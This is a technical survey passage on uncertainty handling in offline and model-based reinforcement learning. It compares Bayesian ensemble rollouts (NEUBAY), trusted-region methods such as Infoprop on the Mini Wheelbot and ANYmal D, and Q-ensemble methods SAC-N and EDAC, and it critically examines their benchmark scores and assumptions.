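### Learning to act in many possible worlds

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether an agent should be pessimistic about missing data at all. They treat each member of an ensemble of dynamics models as a possible world, consistent with the data, that might be the real one. In its strictest form, a pessimistic method looks for the policy with the best return in the worst of these worlds. Ni and colleagues instead maximize the average return:

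maximize (1/N) · Σᵢ J(π, mᵢ)

where J(π, mᵢ) is the return of policy π in world mᵢ. This is a Bayesian approach, with the ensemble standing in for a probability distribution over worlds.

The policy is not told which world it is in, so it takes the whole history of states, actions and rewards as input and can infer the world from that. If the real robot slips more than expected in its first few steps, the policy can respond as it learned to in the slippery worlds.

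Ni and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-armed slot machine. Arm 0 pays out half the time, and the dataset contains 1,000 pulls of arm 0 and none of arm 1. In an ensemble trained on this data, the standard deviation of the predictions is about ten times as large for arm 1 as for arm 0. If the penalty on this disagreement is large enough, an agent always pulls arm 0, regardless of what arm 1 would pay.

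The Bayesian agent trains in some worlds where arm 1 is better and some where it is worse. It learns to try arm 1 briefly and then settle on the better arm. In tests of 100 pulls, it did slightly worse than the pessimistic agent when arm 1 was the worse arm and much better when arm 1 was the better one. For example, an agent that tries arm 1 ten times before deciding loses about 5 of an expected 50 payouts if arm 1 pays 1 percent of the time, and gains about 49 if arm 1 pays 99 percent of the time.

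The example suits the method well because a bad pull does no lasting harm and the ensemble's predictions for arm 1 happened to fall on both sides of 0.5. The data affected those predictions only through what the networks carried over from arm 0, so their spread came largely from the random starting weights.

### Why the rollouts have to be long

Without a penalty, the Q-function's errors become the main danger. Consider the estimated return from a rollout of H steps:

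estimated return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H + γ^H · Q(last state)

The rewards come from the dynamics model, and the last term comes from the Q-function. If the last state is edge-of-reach, any error in its Q-value is multiplied by γ^H in the starting estimate. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 for five steps, 0.53 for 64, 0.08 for 256 and 0.006 for 512. Ni and colleagues therefore use long rollouts to reduce overestimation, whereas most earlier work shortened rollouts to limit model error.

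Their program, NEUBAY, does several things to keep long rollouts accurate. It trains 128 networks and keeps the 100 with the lowest error on held-out data. Each rollout uses a single network throughout, as with TS∞ in PETS. The networks use *layer normalization*, which rescales their internal signals to a fixed size and so limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without it, the worst prediction errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

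NEUBAY also retains some safeguards. It ends a rollout when ensemble disagreement exceeds its highest value in the dataset. This resembles MOReL's boundary, but NEUBAY doesn't penalize the agent for crossing it and uses the Q-function to estimate the return from that point on. Recorded steps also account for between 5 and 95 percent of the training loss, a share that Ni and colleagues set for each dataset. Each target uses the lower of two Q-values drawn from an ensemble of ten. Ni and colleagues reasonably consider this a standard way to stabilize training rather than deliberate pessimism, but it means that no version they tested relies on plain averages alone.

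They changed these parts one at a time. The table shows average scores on the 12 D4RL running datasets.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| NEUBAY | 80.1 |
| Rollouts end at the 99th percentile of disagreement | 45.1 |
| Rollouts end at the 90th percentile | 22.5 |
| Every rollout lasts up to 256 steps | 70.6 |
| Every rollout lasts up to 10 steps | 24.8 |
| Every rollout lasts up to 3 steps | 14.8 |
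| 20 dynamics models | 71.6 |
| 5 dynamics models | 65.9 |
| Small disagreement penalty (λ = 0.2) | 80.4 |
| Large disagreement penalty (λ = 5) | 57.4 |
| Policy without memory | 75.8 |

Rollout length matters most. On most datasets, NEUBAY's rollouts often ran for 64 to 512 steps. Ending them at the 90th percentile of disagreement cut them to between one and ten steps, about the length MOPO uses. The Q-values then rose far above the returns the policy achieved. Sims and colleagues found the same failure with the true dynamics instead of learned ones.

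Policies again did better on HalfCheetah than on Hopper or Walker2d. With ten-step rollouts on the medium datasets, they scored 66.9 on HalfCheetah, 4.8 on Hopper and 4.5 on Walker2d. The rollout length was the same, so the difference must come from the tasks. One possible explanation is that an episode ends when Hopper or Walker2d falls, whereas HalfCheetah always runs to the time limit, so even a poor policy can keep collecting reward.

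Ending rollouts based on ensemble disagreement scored about ten points higher than using a fixed limit of 256 steps. Part of that gain may come from rollouts that ran longer than 256 steps, so disagreement itself probably contributed less.

Long rollouts can also be used with pessimism. In concurrent work, Ni and colleagues describe ADM-v2, which runs rollouts for whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps. It benefits most from long rollouts when its uncertainty penalty is strong. With a light penalty, rollouts that are too long can hurt performance.

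### Where the Bayesian agent wins and loses

NEUBAY was competitive on the running tasks, but its average score was not higher than that of the best pessimistic methods in any of the four task groups.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
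| D4RL ant mazes | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 |

NeoRL uses nearly the same three running tasks as D4RL, but its data come from more predictable policies and so cover fewer situations. In the ant mazes, a four-legged robot receives a reward only when it reaches a goal.

NEUBAY's relative performance varied with the type of dataset, which the averages do not show. The pattern partly fits the slot-machine example. Ni and colleagues sorted the 33 datasets by the quality and coverage of the recorded behaviour. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. For example, it scored 34.1 on Walker2d random, beating the previous best of 27.9, but 54.2 on Hopper medium, where the best pessimistic method scored 110.8.

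Adding a disagreement penalty with λ = 0.2 raised the Hopper medium score from 54.2 to 105.8. With λ = 0.04, the Hopper random score rose from 24.5 to 48.2, but the average over four ant-maze datasets fell from 43.2 to 5.0. Whether pessimism helps, and how much of it is best, therefore depends on the dataset. The comparison somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues chose the other settings for that version and kept them when they added the penalty.

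They chose those settings by their returns in the real environment, and the settings for the pessimistic methods in the comparison were chosen the same way. They list choosing settings without the real environment as future work.

Removing NEUBAY's memory lowered its score by about four points on the D4RL running tasks and raised its average on NeoRL from 64.7 to 66.8. Scores should have dropped sharply if NEUBAY succeeded by identifying the real world as it went along, so most of its success on running tasks seems to come from long rollouts and a large ensemble. Memory mattered much more in the ant mazes, where the average on four datasets fell from 43.2 to 1.3 without it, and on Hopper medium-replay, where the score fell from 110.6 to 47.2.

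### When all the worlds are wrong in the same way

The earlier example with three actions shows how a shared error affects this approach. Action A is the best, and B and C both have a true value of 0. The ensemble members' estimates for B vary widely, while every member overestimates C.

A Bayesian agent might well try B, since B's average predicted reward is high. But its training includes a world where B's reward is −2, so it can learn to return to A after a disappointing result. C beats A in every training world, so sticking with C was always right during training. When the real environment gives a reward of 0 for C, the agent sees a history that no training world could have produced, and its response depends on how the network happens to generalize. The agent can use its memory to choose between the worlds in its ensemble, but it can't reliably recognize that the real one is missing.

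The same problem affects exploration. If every ensemble member had predicted that arm 1 of the slot machine pays 20 percent of the time, the agent would have had no reason to try it, even if the true rate was 99 percent.

A disagreement penalty would also miss these errors, so dropping it does no harm here. The longer rollouts do add a risk, because five steps keep the agent near recorded states, while several hundred can carry it into regions where only the disagreement limit stops it. In 5 of the 18 tests, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was below 0.6. Ni and colleagues reply that NEUBAY uses disagreement only as a cutoff, so disagreement only has to exceed the limit where errors are severe. That is a fair answer to noisy rankings, but disagreement can stay well below the limit when all 100 members share a severe error.

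Their theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the true dynamics are among the possible worlds. Under that assumption, they prove that one can construct a problem in which the Bayesian policy beats the pessimistic one by a definite margin. The assumption nearly holds in the slot-machine example, where a world is just two payout rates and the guesses covered a wide range. For a simulated runner, one of 100 neural networks would have to match the physics everywhere.

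Even when the ensemble includes the true world, the agent's own experiments can harm it. If entering the icy bend fast works in 95 worlds and causes a crash in five, the average return may favour trying it, but the agent can't use what it learned after a crash. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety matters.

### Giving the worst models more weight

A compromise is to keep a distribution over worlds but tilt it toward the bad ones. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, do this separately for each state and action. Their method, PhyB, asks what value each ensemble member predicts for the next step, keeps the k lowest predictions q₁ to q_k, and averages them with weights

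weight of qᵢ ∝ exp(−qᵢ / temperature)

A temperature near zero gives the lowest prediction almost all the weight, and a high temperature weights the k predictions nearly equally. Suppose five members predict values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. With k = 3 and a temperature of 2, PhyB uses a value of about 2.8, while the plain average is 6 and the minimum is 2. Lin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results with fixed settings on D4RL and on tasks with random dynamics. Not having to tune the method for each dataset would make it easier to use offline.

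They also bound how far PhyB can overestimate a policy's return on average. If the true dynamics are in the ensemble with probability 1 − δ, the overestimate is at most

2δγ²·R_max·d/(1−γ)³ + temperature · γ·log k/(1−γ)

where R_max is the largest possible reward and d measures how far the true dynamics can be from the models PhyB keeps when the ensemble lacks them. Lin and colleagues describe PhyB's estimate as a strict lower bound on the true return when δ = 0, but the second term remains unless k = 1 or the temperature is zero.

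The first term is the more serious weakness. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it equals about 19,600 · d, although no return can exceed 100. Lin and colleagues argue that enough data and a large pool of models make it easy to include the true dynamics. That is plausible near the data, but if the models share an error far from the data, they are all wrong there, and PhyB can only shift weight among them.

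## Robots trained inside uncertainty-limited models

A dynamics model is unreliable far from its training data, so another option is to keep simulated rollouts near that data. MOReL does this for agents trained offline. A group at RWTH Aachen University developed the idea for agents that keep collecting data, beginning with *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024). The group has also used it to train a physical robot. The agent uses its model only in a *trusted region*, where the ensemble members nearly agree, and this region grows as the agent collects more data.

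The case for this approach starts with a bound on how far the model can overestimate a policy's return. Frauenknecht and colleagues explain that the bound depends on rollout length and on the largest model error in the region the rollouts use. MBPO keeps rollouts short. Limiting the region instead allows long rollouts, which capture the delayed effects of an action. As in MOReL, ensemble disagreement is a proxy for the unknown model error.

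### Why trajectory sampling exaggerates randomness

Long rollouts cause problems even where the ensemble members nearly agree. Most later systems adopted the TS1 sampling rule from PETS. TS1 switches between members at random, so their disagreement widens the spread of the rollouts as if it were randomness in the environment.

Suppose a robot's motion is deterministic, and the ensemble members' predictions of its position differ by a standard deviation of 1 cm at each step. Switching members at random adds an independent error of about 1 cm per step, so after 100 steps the simulated positions have a standard deviation of 10 cm, while the real robot always ends up in the same place. The spread grows faster if the motion is unstable, because errors compound. A policy trained on these rollouts learns to handle randomness that does not exist, in states the robot may never reach.

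### Infoprop

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, remove this extra spread from the rollout but keep a running total of the uncertainty behind it. Their method, Infoprop, handles each number in the state as follows:

1. It combines the members' predictions into one mean, m, giving more weight to members that predict less noise. The combined noise variance, a, is the harmonic mean of the members' variances.
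2. It measures disagreement, b, as the average squared distance between the members' means and m.
3. It samples a next state, x, from a randomly chosen member, as TS1 does.
4. It moves x toward the combined mean and adds a little noise:

next state = m + K · (x − m) + noise of variance (1 − K) · a, where K = a/(a + b)

The sample x has a variance of about a + b. The new state therefore has a variance of K²(a + b) + (1 − K)a, which simplifies to a, the noise variance alone. If a and b are both 1, TS1 produces a variance of 2 and Infoprop a variance of 1.

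The variance of the added noise, (1 − K)a, measures the remaining uncertainty about what the real environment would have done. Infoprop converts this variance into entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and counts the entropy as information lost. When the ensemble members agree exactly, K is 1 and the step loses no information.

A rollout ends when the loss on a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of the loss on recorded steps, or when its total loss exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile. The second limit allows about 100 steps of the best quality, or fewer of lower quality. Frauenknecht and colleagues used these settings for every task without tuning them, which is a practical advantage over MOPO's λ.

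However, Infoprop's loss can miss wide disagreement between ensemble members when the predicted noise is very small. The remaining variance equals ab/(a + b), which is always smaller than the noise variance a. If two members predict speeds of 2 and 8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the remaining variance is just under 0.01. If their predictions were only 0.6 apart, it would still be 0.009. Chua and colleagues had already seen noise estimates collapse to zero away from the data.

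### What the trusted region assumes

Within the trusted region, Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the ensemble is *consistent*, which here means that the predicted noise is at least as large as the real noise, and *unbiased*, which means that the average prediction equals the true average next state.

Assuming an unbiased ensemble excludes shared error, which sets the squared error of the mean prediction to zero in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity. Any remaining error then appears as disagreement between the ensemble's members, so limiting disagreement also limits error.

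The program cannot check this because it uses the ensemble's own predictions to set the region's boundary. An action like C in the earlier example, which every member overrates by the same amount, would fall inside the region. Frauenknecht and colleagues support the assumption with a toy example in which Infoprop's rollouts closely matched the true distribution, and they report similar behaviour on harder tasks. This is reasonable evidence that the assumption holds for typical rollouts, but an optimizer may favour the rollouts where it fails.

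In simulation, the full agent, Infoprop-Dyna, learned faster than MBPO and reached higher final returns. Its rollouts on Hopper ran for up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for MBPO. However, its rollouts became shorter during training on Ant, and its learning was unstable on Humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the Q-functions were overfitting.

### On hardware: the Mini Wheelbot

The Mini Wheelbot is a small unicycle robot that falls over unless its controller keeps balancing it. Turning is especially hard, and *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) notes that classic linear methods cannot control turning. Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Learning to Race in Minutes*, used Infoprop-Dyna to teach the robot to race around a fixed track. The policy set the motor torques directly. Its reward increased with speed along the track and decreased with distance from the centre line, with a penalty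 for crashing or leaving the track.

Training began with one minute of data from a person steering the robot by joystick through an existing controller. The robot then ran its current policy and sent the data to a computing cluster, which retrained the ensemble and improved the policy in rollouts simulated by the ensemble. Training used no physics simulator. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience and reached its best performance after 11.

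| | Average speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick with model predictive control | 0.15 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| Learned policy | 0.50 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

The learned policy took fast corners with controlled wheel slip, which would be difficult to reproduce in a hand-built simulator. This is impressive for 11 minutes of data, but the baseline was weak. It was an approximation of model predictive control, which plans with a model at every step, and nobody had designed it for racing.

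The result also comes from a single training run, and no comparison run left out the uncertainty thresholds. It therefore shows that a robot can learn quickly from an ensemble with these limits, but not how much the limits contributed. Continued data collection may have mattered as much, because new data can correct even an error that all the ensemble members share.

### In simulation: avoiding failures while learning

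Learning from mistakes in this way is a poor option for a robot that could break. The group also designed two methods to prevent failures during training, but has tested them only in simulation.

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a second policy that acts as a safety filter. In each state, the filter divides actions into allowed and forbidden ones and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. It trains entirely inside the dynamics model, where it receives a reward of 1 for every safe step. A rollout that reaches a failure or leaves the trusted region ends with the same penalty, 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. The filtered agent then collects real data, which expands the trusted region, so the next filter can forbid fewer actions.

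This method, Dyna-SAuR, reduced failures by at least two orders of magnitude on Walker and on a task in which a cart must carry a balanced pole close to the end of its track. On the cart task, each of the ten runs had at most one failure. But on both tasks, Dyna-SAuR earned lower returns than Infoprop-Dyna without a filter.

The failure counts also leave out the initial data, which came from controllers without safety limits. The cart needed 30,000 initial steps and Walker needed 4 million. At 50 steps a second, 4 million steps would take a physical robot about 22 hours.

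Eisele and colleagues also checked the trusted region directly. For five successive models of the cart, they compared predictions with the simulator on two grids of 6,561 states, trying 32 random actions in each state. Every prediction inside the region had an error below 0.01, though many accurate predictions fell outside it. This is the best evidence here against large shared errors. The actions were random rather than chosen by an optimizer, but the cart has only one control, so 32 actions cover most of the possibilities. They report no such check for Walker, which has six controls and so gives an optimizer a far wider range of actions to search.

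*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents the other method, UPSi. Before each action, UPSi looks for a plan that keeps every possible outcome within the safety limits and the trusted region while changing the agent's proposed action as little as possible. It measures trust by K itself, averaged over the numbers in the state. In the example with speeds of 2 and 8, K is about 0.001, so UPSi would detect the disagreement that barely shows up in Infoprop's loss.

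Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that UPSi's predicted range contains every outcome that can really occur, provided the ensemble is consistent and unbiased and the dynamics are smooth. The range's width depends on predicted noise, not on disagreement among the ensemble's members. An error the members share would therefore shift the whole range away from the real outcomes without widening it, and the guarantee would fail.

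In a simulated cart test, 100,000 trajectories stayed within the predicted range, but the calculation used constants that are usually unknown in practice. Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the method for use during training, so the proof no longer applies to that version. It still violated fewer safety limits than an earlier ensemble-based filter with no certainty requirement, most clearly on the cart and a drone, while achieving similar returns. The planning step is slow, and the team leaves tests on physical robots to future work.

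Disagreement may not track error in models that work from camera images. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) studied models that compress images into a learned summary of the state and make their predictions in that compressed form. In four simulated tasks, rollouts that started in unfamiliar states tended to drift back toward familiar ones. Disagreement then fell even though the predicted motion remained far from the true motion. When the familiar states had high rewards, the model overestimated the return. A threshold on disagreement might still end such a rollout at its uncertain start, but disagreement no longer reveals the error once the rollout looks familiar again.

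### Offline training for a four-legged robot

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, used a MOPO-style penalty to train policies offline for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 controlled joints. In their dynamics model, a shared network processes the last 32 steps, and five separate output networks each predict the next step. The penalty is λ times the variance of the five predictions, so it measures their disagreement, unlike the original MOPO penalty. Policies train on 100-step rollouts.

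In this design, a mistake in the shared network affects all five outputs, so they can share the same error. The model also feeds its average prediction back in at each step, which Singh found can keep disagreement too small over long rollouts. In the example Li and colleagues show, disagreement still rose with the prediction error.

The policy's behaviour depended strongly on λ:

- At 0.5 or below, the policy earned high imagined reward but fell, collided or failed to walk when tested.
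- At 1.0, it walked well.
- At 2.0 or above, it stood still or made only small movements.

Li and colleagues italicize the word "real" when describing the dynamics in this test, which probably means that a simulator stood in for the robot. According to the ETH Zurich project page, both kinds of failure also occurred on hardware. A λ that is too large is only four times one that is too small, which leaves little room for error when tuning offline.

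Further simulated tests covered a robot arm, a humanoid and ANYmal D. The most informative comparison is between the method with and without its penalty. Without the penalty, policies could still succeed on the arm when the data were broad enough, but they collided and fell in the walking tasks. This comparison is stronger evidence for a disagreement penalty than the Mini Wheelbot run, because the penalty was the main difference between the two versions.

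For the hardware test, Li and colleagues collected about an hour of data, or 180,000 steps, from ANYmal D while an existing policy followed random speed commands inside a safety boundary. The data contained no falls or collisions. They trained a new policy from real data and ran it on the robot, but they show the result in a video and don't report measured performance. In an appendix, they write that the penalty alone was "insufficient for fully stable policy learning", partly because the real data did not record which feet were touching the ground. They recommend adding simulated data, which weakens the paper's claim to have removed the need for a simulator. On the project page, they later describe hardware performance as comparable to that of strong methods that learn online, while relying "primarily" on offline data.

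### A simulated reproduction and adaptive truncation

In September 2026, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* reproduced the penalty experiment on a simulated ANYmal D. The released code covered only online training and included no dataset, so the reproduction used a new implementation and new data. A higher λ narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated reward and lowered the imagined reward, consistent with Li and colleagues' findings.

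The reproduction also tested the original paper's released dynamics model on the reproduction's own data, where its predictions were about as bad as always guessing the average. The data were different, so this does not contradict the original results, but it shows how poorly such a model can transfer even between datasets for the same type of robot. The comparison did not report whether the model's five outputs disagreed on this data, so it is unclear whether a penalty based on disagreement could have detected the problem.

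The paper's main proposal uses disagreement to train the dynamics model itself. The model trains by predicting several steps ahead from its own predictions, but early on the later steps are too inaccurate to be useful. *Adaptive truncation* stops each sequence of predictions once disagreement passes a threshold, so the sequences lengthen as the model improves. The table gives average prediction errors over three training runs, in standard deviations of the data.

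| Training sequences | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| Reimplementation of Li and colleagues | 0.321 | 0.419 |
| Adaptive truncation | 0.288 | 0.389 |

Adaptive truncation had the lowest error over 160 steps and matched the accuracy of fixed 32-step training with 72 percent fewer prediction steps. However, a model trained on the same schedule of lengths without using disagreement was just as accurate, so the improvement came from the schedule, which disagreement had helped to find. Although adaptive truncation produced a more accurate model, policy training went about equally well with it and with fixed 32-step sequences.

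## SAC-N and EDAC: taking the lowest of many value estimates

An offline agent can also learn Q-functions directly from the recorded steps, without a dynamics model. The main source of errors is then the policy's choice of next action, a′. To guard against these errors, An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, trained many Q-functions and always used the lowest estimate. This simple method beat the more elaborate methods of the time.

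### The minimum as a penalty

Standard SAC already trains two Q-functions and puts the lower estimate in each target, which counters ordinary overestimation. SAC-N raises the number from two to N. For a recorded step (s, a, r, s′), the policy picks a′ at s′, and all N networks train toward the same target:

target = r + γ · [minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′) − β · log π(a′|s′)]

The β term is SAC's usual bonus for keeping the policy random. The policy in turn trains to maximize minⱼ Qⱼ(s, a), plus the same bonus, at the recorded states. (MSG, a later method, gives each network its own target.)

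Taking a minimum looks different from subtracting a multiple of the disagreement, but the two are close. If the N estimates were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, then

expected minimum ≈ m − c(N) · σ, with c(N) = Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1))

Here π is the number 3.14…, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations.

| Networks, N | Weight on disagreement, c(N) |
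|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.56 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 3.03 |

N therefore sets the weight on σ, as λ does elsewhere, but the weight grows slowly with N. Going from 50 networks to 500 adds less than 0.8 to the weight, and a weight of 4 would take about 19,000 networks. Increasing N also has no effect where σ is zero, and little effect where σ is small. In the earlier example with three actions, 500 networks that varied as little as the five did on action C would lower C's estimate from 2.5 to about 2.3, and they would lower action A's estimate by the same amount. The mean m in the formula is the average estimate this training procedure produces, which may be far from the true value.

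### Scores and ensemble sizes

An and colleagues tested SAC-N on 18 D4RL locomotion datasets. The table gives normalized scores on nine of them, with the number of networks in brackets. EDAC is their improved version of SAC-N.

| Dataset | SAC | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 (10) | 65.9 (10) |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 0.8 | 45.3 | 63.9 (10) | 61.3 (10) |
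| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 28.4 | 95.0 | 107.1 (10) | 106.3 (10) |
| Hopper medium | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 (500) | 101.6 (50) |
| Hopper medium-replay | 7.4 | 86.3 | 101.8 (200) | 101.0 (50) |
| Hopper medium-expert | 0.7 | 96.9 | 110.1 (200) | 110.7 (50) |
| Walker2d medium | −0.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 (20) | 92.5 (10) |
| Walker2d medium-replay | −0.4 | 76.8 | 78.7 (20) | 87.1 (10) |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 1.9 | 109.1 | 116.7 (20) | 114.7 (10) |
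| Average of all 18 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

SAC-N beat CQL on 16 of the 18 datasets. It also chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL did. An uncertainty penalty is attractive mainly because it lets the policy try new actions when all the networks give them high values. Pessimism slightly lowered the score on HalfCheetah full-replay, the complete training record of an agent that reached expert level. Plain SAC scored 86.8 there and SAC-N scored 84.5, presumably because such broad data leave few errors to guard against.

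Adding Q-functions can make a method perform worse. When An and colleagues raised the number of Q-functions in CQL from 2 to 100, its score on Hopper medium fell from 61.9 to 43.7. CQL already lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, so the extra pessimism probably made it too cautious.

SAC-N is weakest on Hopper, where it needed 200 to 500 networks. An and colleagues found these numbers by trying several for each task, so N is as hard to set offline as λ. The Hopper result is also fragile. An and colleagues reported a score of 100.3 on Hopper medium, but *UNIQ* lists 40.8, taken from another group's reruns. On a robotic-hand task with only 5,000 recorded steps of people twirling a pen, SAC-N scored 9.5, below plain imitation at 25.8.

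### The direction in which the slopes line up

The one-legged runner needed 500 networks even though it has only three motors. An and colleagues traced this problem to the networks' *action gradients*. The gradient ∇Qⱼ describes how network j's estimate changes as each torque increases.

Take a recorded action a, and suppose that training has brought all the networks to the same value Q there. Now move a short distance k from a in some direction w. Each estimate changes along a nearly straight line:

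Qⱼ(s, a + kw) ≈ Q + k · (w · ∇Qⱼ)

The value Q is the same for every network, so only the slopes differ, and the variance of the estimates is

variance ≈ k² · wᵀ Var(∇Q) w

where Var(∇Q) is the variance matrix of the gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, this matrix is small along at least one w, and the policy can leave the data that way with almost no penalty.

An and colleagues put a bound on it. Suppose the gradients have length 1, the action has d dimensions, and the least similar pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of 1 − ε. Then in the direction of least disagreement

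variance ≤ (1/d) · ((N − 1)/N) · k² · ε

With six torques, ten networks and ε = 0.1, the standard deviation one unit away is at most 0.12.

A robot with two torques and four networks shows what this means for a policy. All four networks value the recorded action at 10.

| Network | Gradient | Estimate after moving 1 along torque 1 | Estimate after moving 1 along torque 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 10.8 | 10.6 |
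| 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Mean | (0.9, 0) | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Minimum | | 10.8 | 9.4 |

Taking the minimum works along torque 2, where the minimum falls below 10 and the policy does not move. Along torque 1 the minimum rises to 10.8, so the policy moves even if the true value there is 5. Five hundred networks with the same spread of slopes would lower the estimate only to about 10.6. The weight on disagreement would have to exceed 9 to keep the policy from moving, and no feasible number of networks gives a weight that large.

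Near a recorded action, the lowest estimate rises in a direction exactly when every network's slope in that direction is positive. One network with a zero or negative slope is therefore enough to keep the policy from leaving the data in that direction, but the policy can still leave if all the networks have positive slopes by mistake.

The direction with the highest predicted gain in the example is also the weak one because gradients of equal length that fan out around a common direction differ mostly at right angles to it and very little along it. An optimizer that maximizes the estimates therefore tends to move in the direction where they disagree least. Real gradients also differ in length, which adds some disagreement along the common direction, but An and colleagues leave this out for simplicity.

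The EDAC paper's evidence that gradient alignment matters comes from an experiment on Hopper medium that varied the number of networks, N, and recorded the policy's return and the cosine similarity between the gradients of the least similar pair of networks. Policies did badly when even that pair was closely aligned. But ten networks form 45 pairs and 500 networks form 124,750, so the least similar pair will tend to be less similar in a larger ensemble, even if something else causes the better returns.

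### Random actions and chosen actions

An and colleagues also checked that the networks disagree more on actions away from the data. While training ten networks on HalfCheetah medium, they compared actions from the dataset with actions drawn uniformly at random. Throughout training, the value estimates for the random actions had a much larger standard deviation and a much larger gap between their mean and minimum. Adding networks widened the difference.

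No optimizer chose those actions. By the variance formula, the variance along a random direction is, on average, the mean of the matrix's variances, but a policy can look for the direction with the smallest. In the two-torque example, the average variance one unit away is 0.095, a standard deviation of 0.31, while the standard deviation along the policy's direction is 0.10. A test on random actions would thus overstate the protection threefold, and the overstatement can grow with the number of torques, because one weak direction counts for less in the average. The check shows that the ensemble reacts to unfamiliar actions in general, but not how it reacts to the ones a policy trained on the minimum will pick.

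### EDAC: forcing the gradients apart

*Ensemble-diversified actor-critic* (EDAC) is SAC-N with one more term in the loss of the Q-functions:

loss = squared Bellman error + (η/(N − 1)) · sum over pairs of the cosine similarity of ∇Qᵢ and ∇Qⱼ

The cosine is taken at recorded states and actions, and η sets the strength. An and colleagues wanted to raise the smallest variance in any direction directly, but that takes a lot of computation. Reducing the similarities raises the total variance instead. If the gradients end up evenly spread, the variance is the same in every direction.

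In the two-torque example, a full-strength term might turn the gradients into (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is zero, so moving in any direction lowers at least one network's estimate, and the minimum falls. Each recorded action is then a small peak of the pessimistic value, and a policy that starts there stays there, so in the limit EDAC becomes something like imitation.

Its scores on Hopper with 50 networks fit that reading.

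| η | Random | Medium | Medium-replay | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 | 7.3 | 100.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 102.2 | 100.3 | 110.3 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 101.6 | 101.0 | 110.1 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 94.5 | 100.2 | 109.8 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 75.5 | 20.6 | 109.9 |

Without the diversity term, an ensemble of 50 networks fails on the medium and expert data, but it works on both with a small η. A large η does no harm on expert data, where copying works well. But it ruins the score on medium-replay data and steadily lowers the score on random data, where the agent has to improve on the behavior in the data.

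EDAC matched SAC-N's average using 10 networks on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 50 on Hopper. On Hopper medium, it used 1.8 GB of graphics memory, compared with 5.1 GB for SAC-N with 500 networks, and each training step took about 30 percent less time.

An and colleagues tried forcing the networks to disagree by adding a term that raises the variance of their Q-values at recorded actions, but this did not work on the Walker2d expert data. At a low weight, the Q-values grew without limit. At the highest weight, their standard deviation was 10.6 at recorded actions and 15.1 at random ones, and the policy's return was 368. With EDAC, the standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5, and the return was 5,236. The penalty has to be small at recorded actions and large elsewhere, and EDAC achieves this because it varies only the slopes, which lets the networks still agree at recorded actions.

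However, the diversity term acts only at recorded actions, and the argument for it assumes that each network's value estimate changes linearly with the action. Farther from the recorded actions, the estimates can converge again, and nothing in the loss prevents a shared overestimate. The term also pushes the networks' slopes apart whether or not the data determine them. Part of the disagreement among EDAC's networks is therefore a penalty on distance from the recorded actions, scaled by η, and only part reflects what the networks failed to learn.

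### Larger batches in place of larger ensembles

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, used fewer networks and no diversity term. They trained SAC-N on batches of 10,000 recorded steps instead of the usual 256, and multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size, or about six. On the nine datasets in the table above, their version averaged 93.4, the same as EDAC and slightly more than SAC-N's 92.6. It never used more than 50 networks, and it reached its final scores about four times as fast as earlier ensemble methods.

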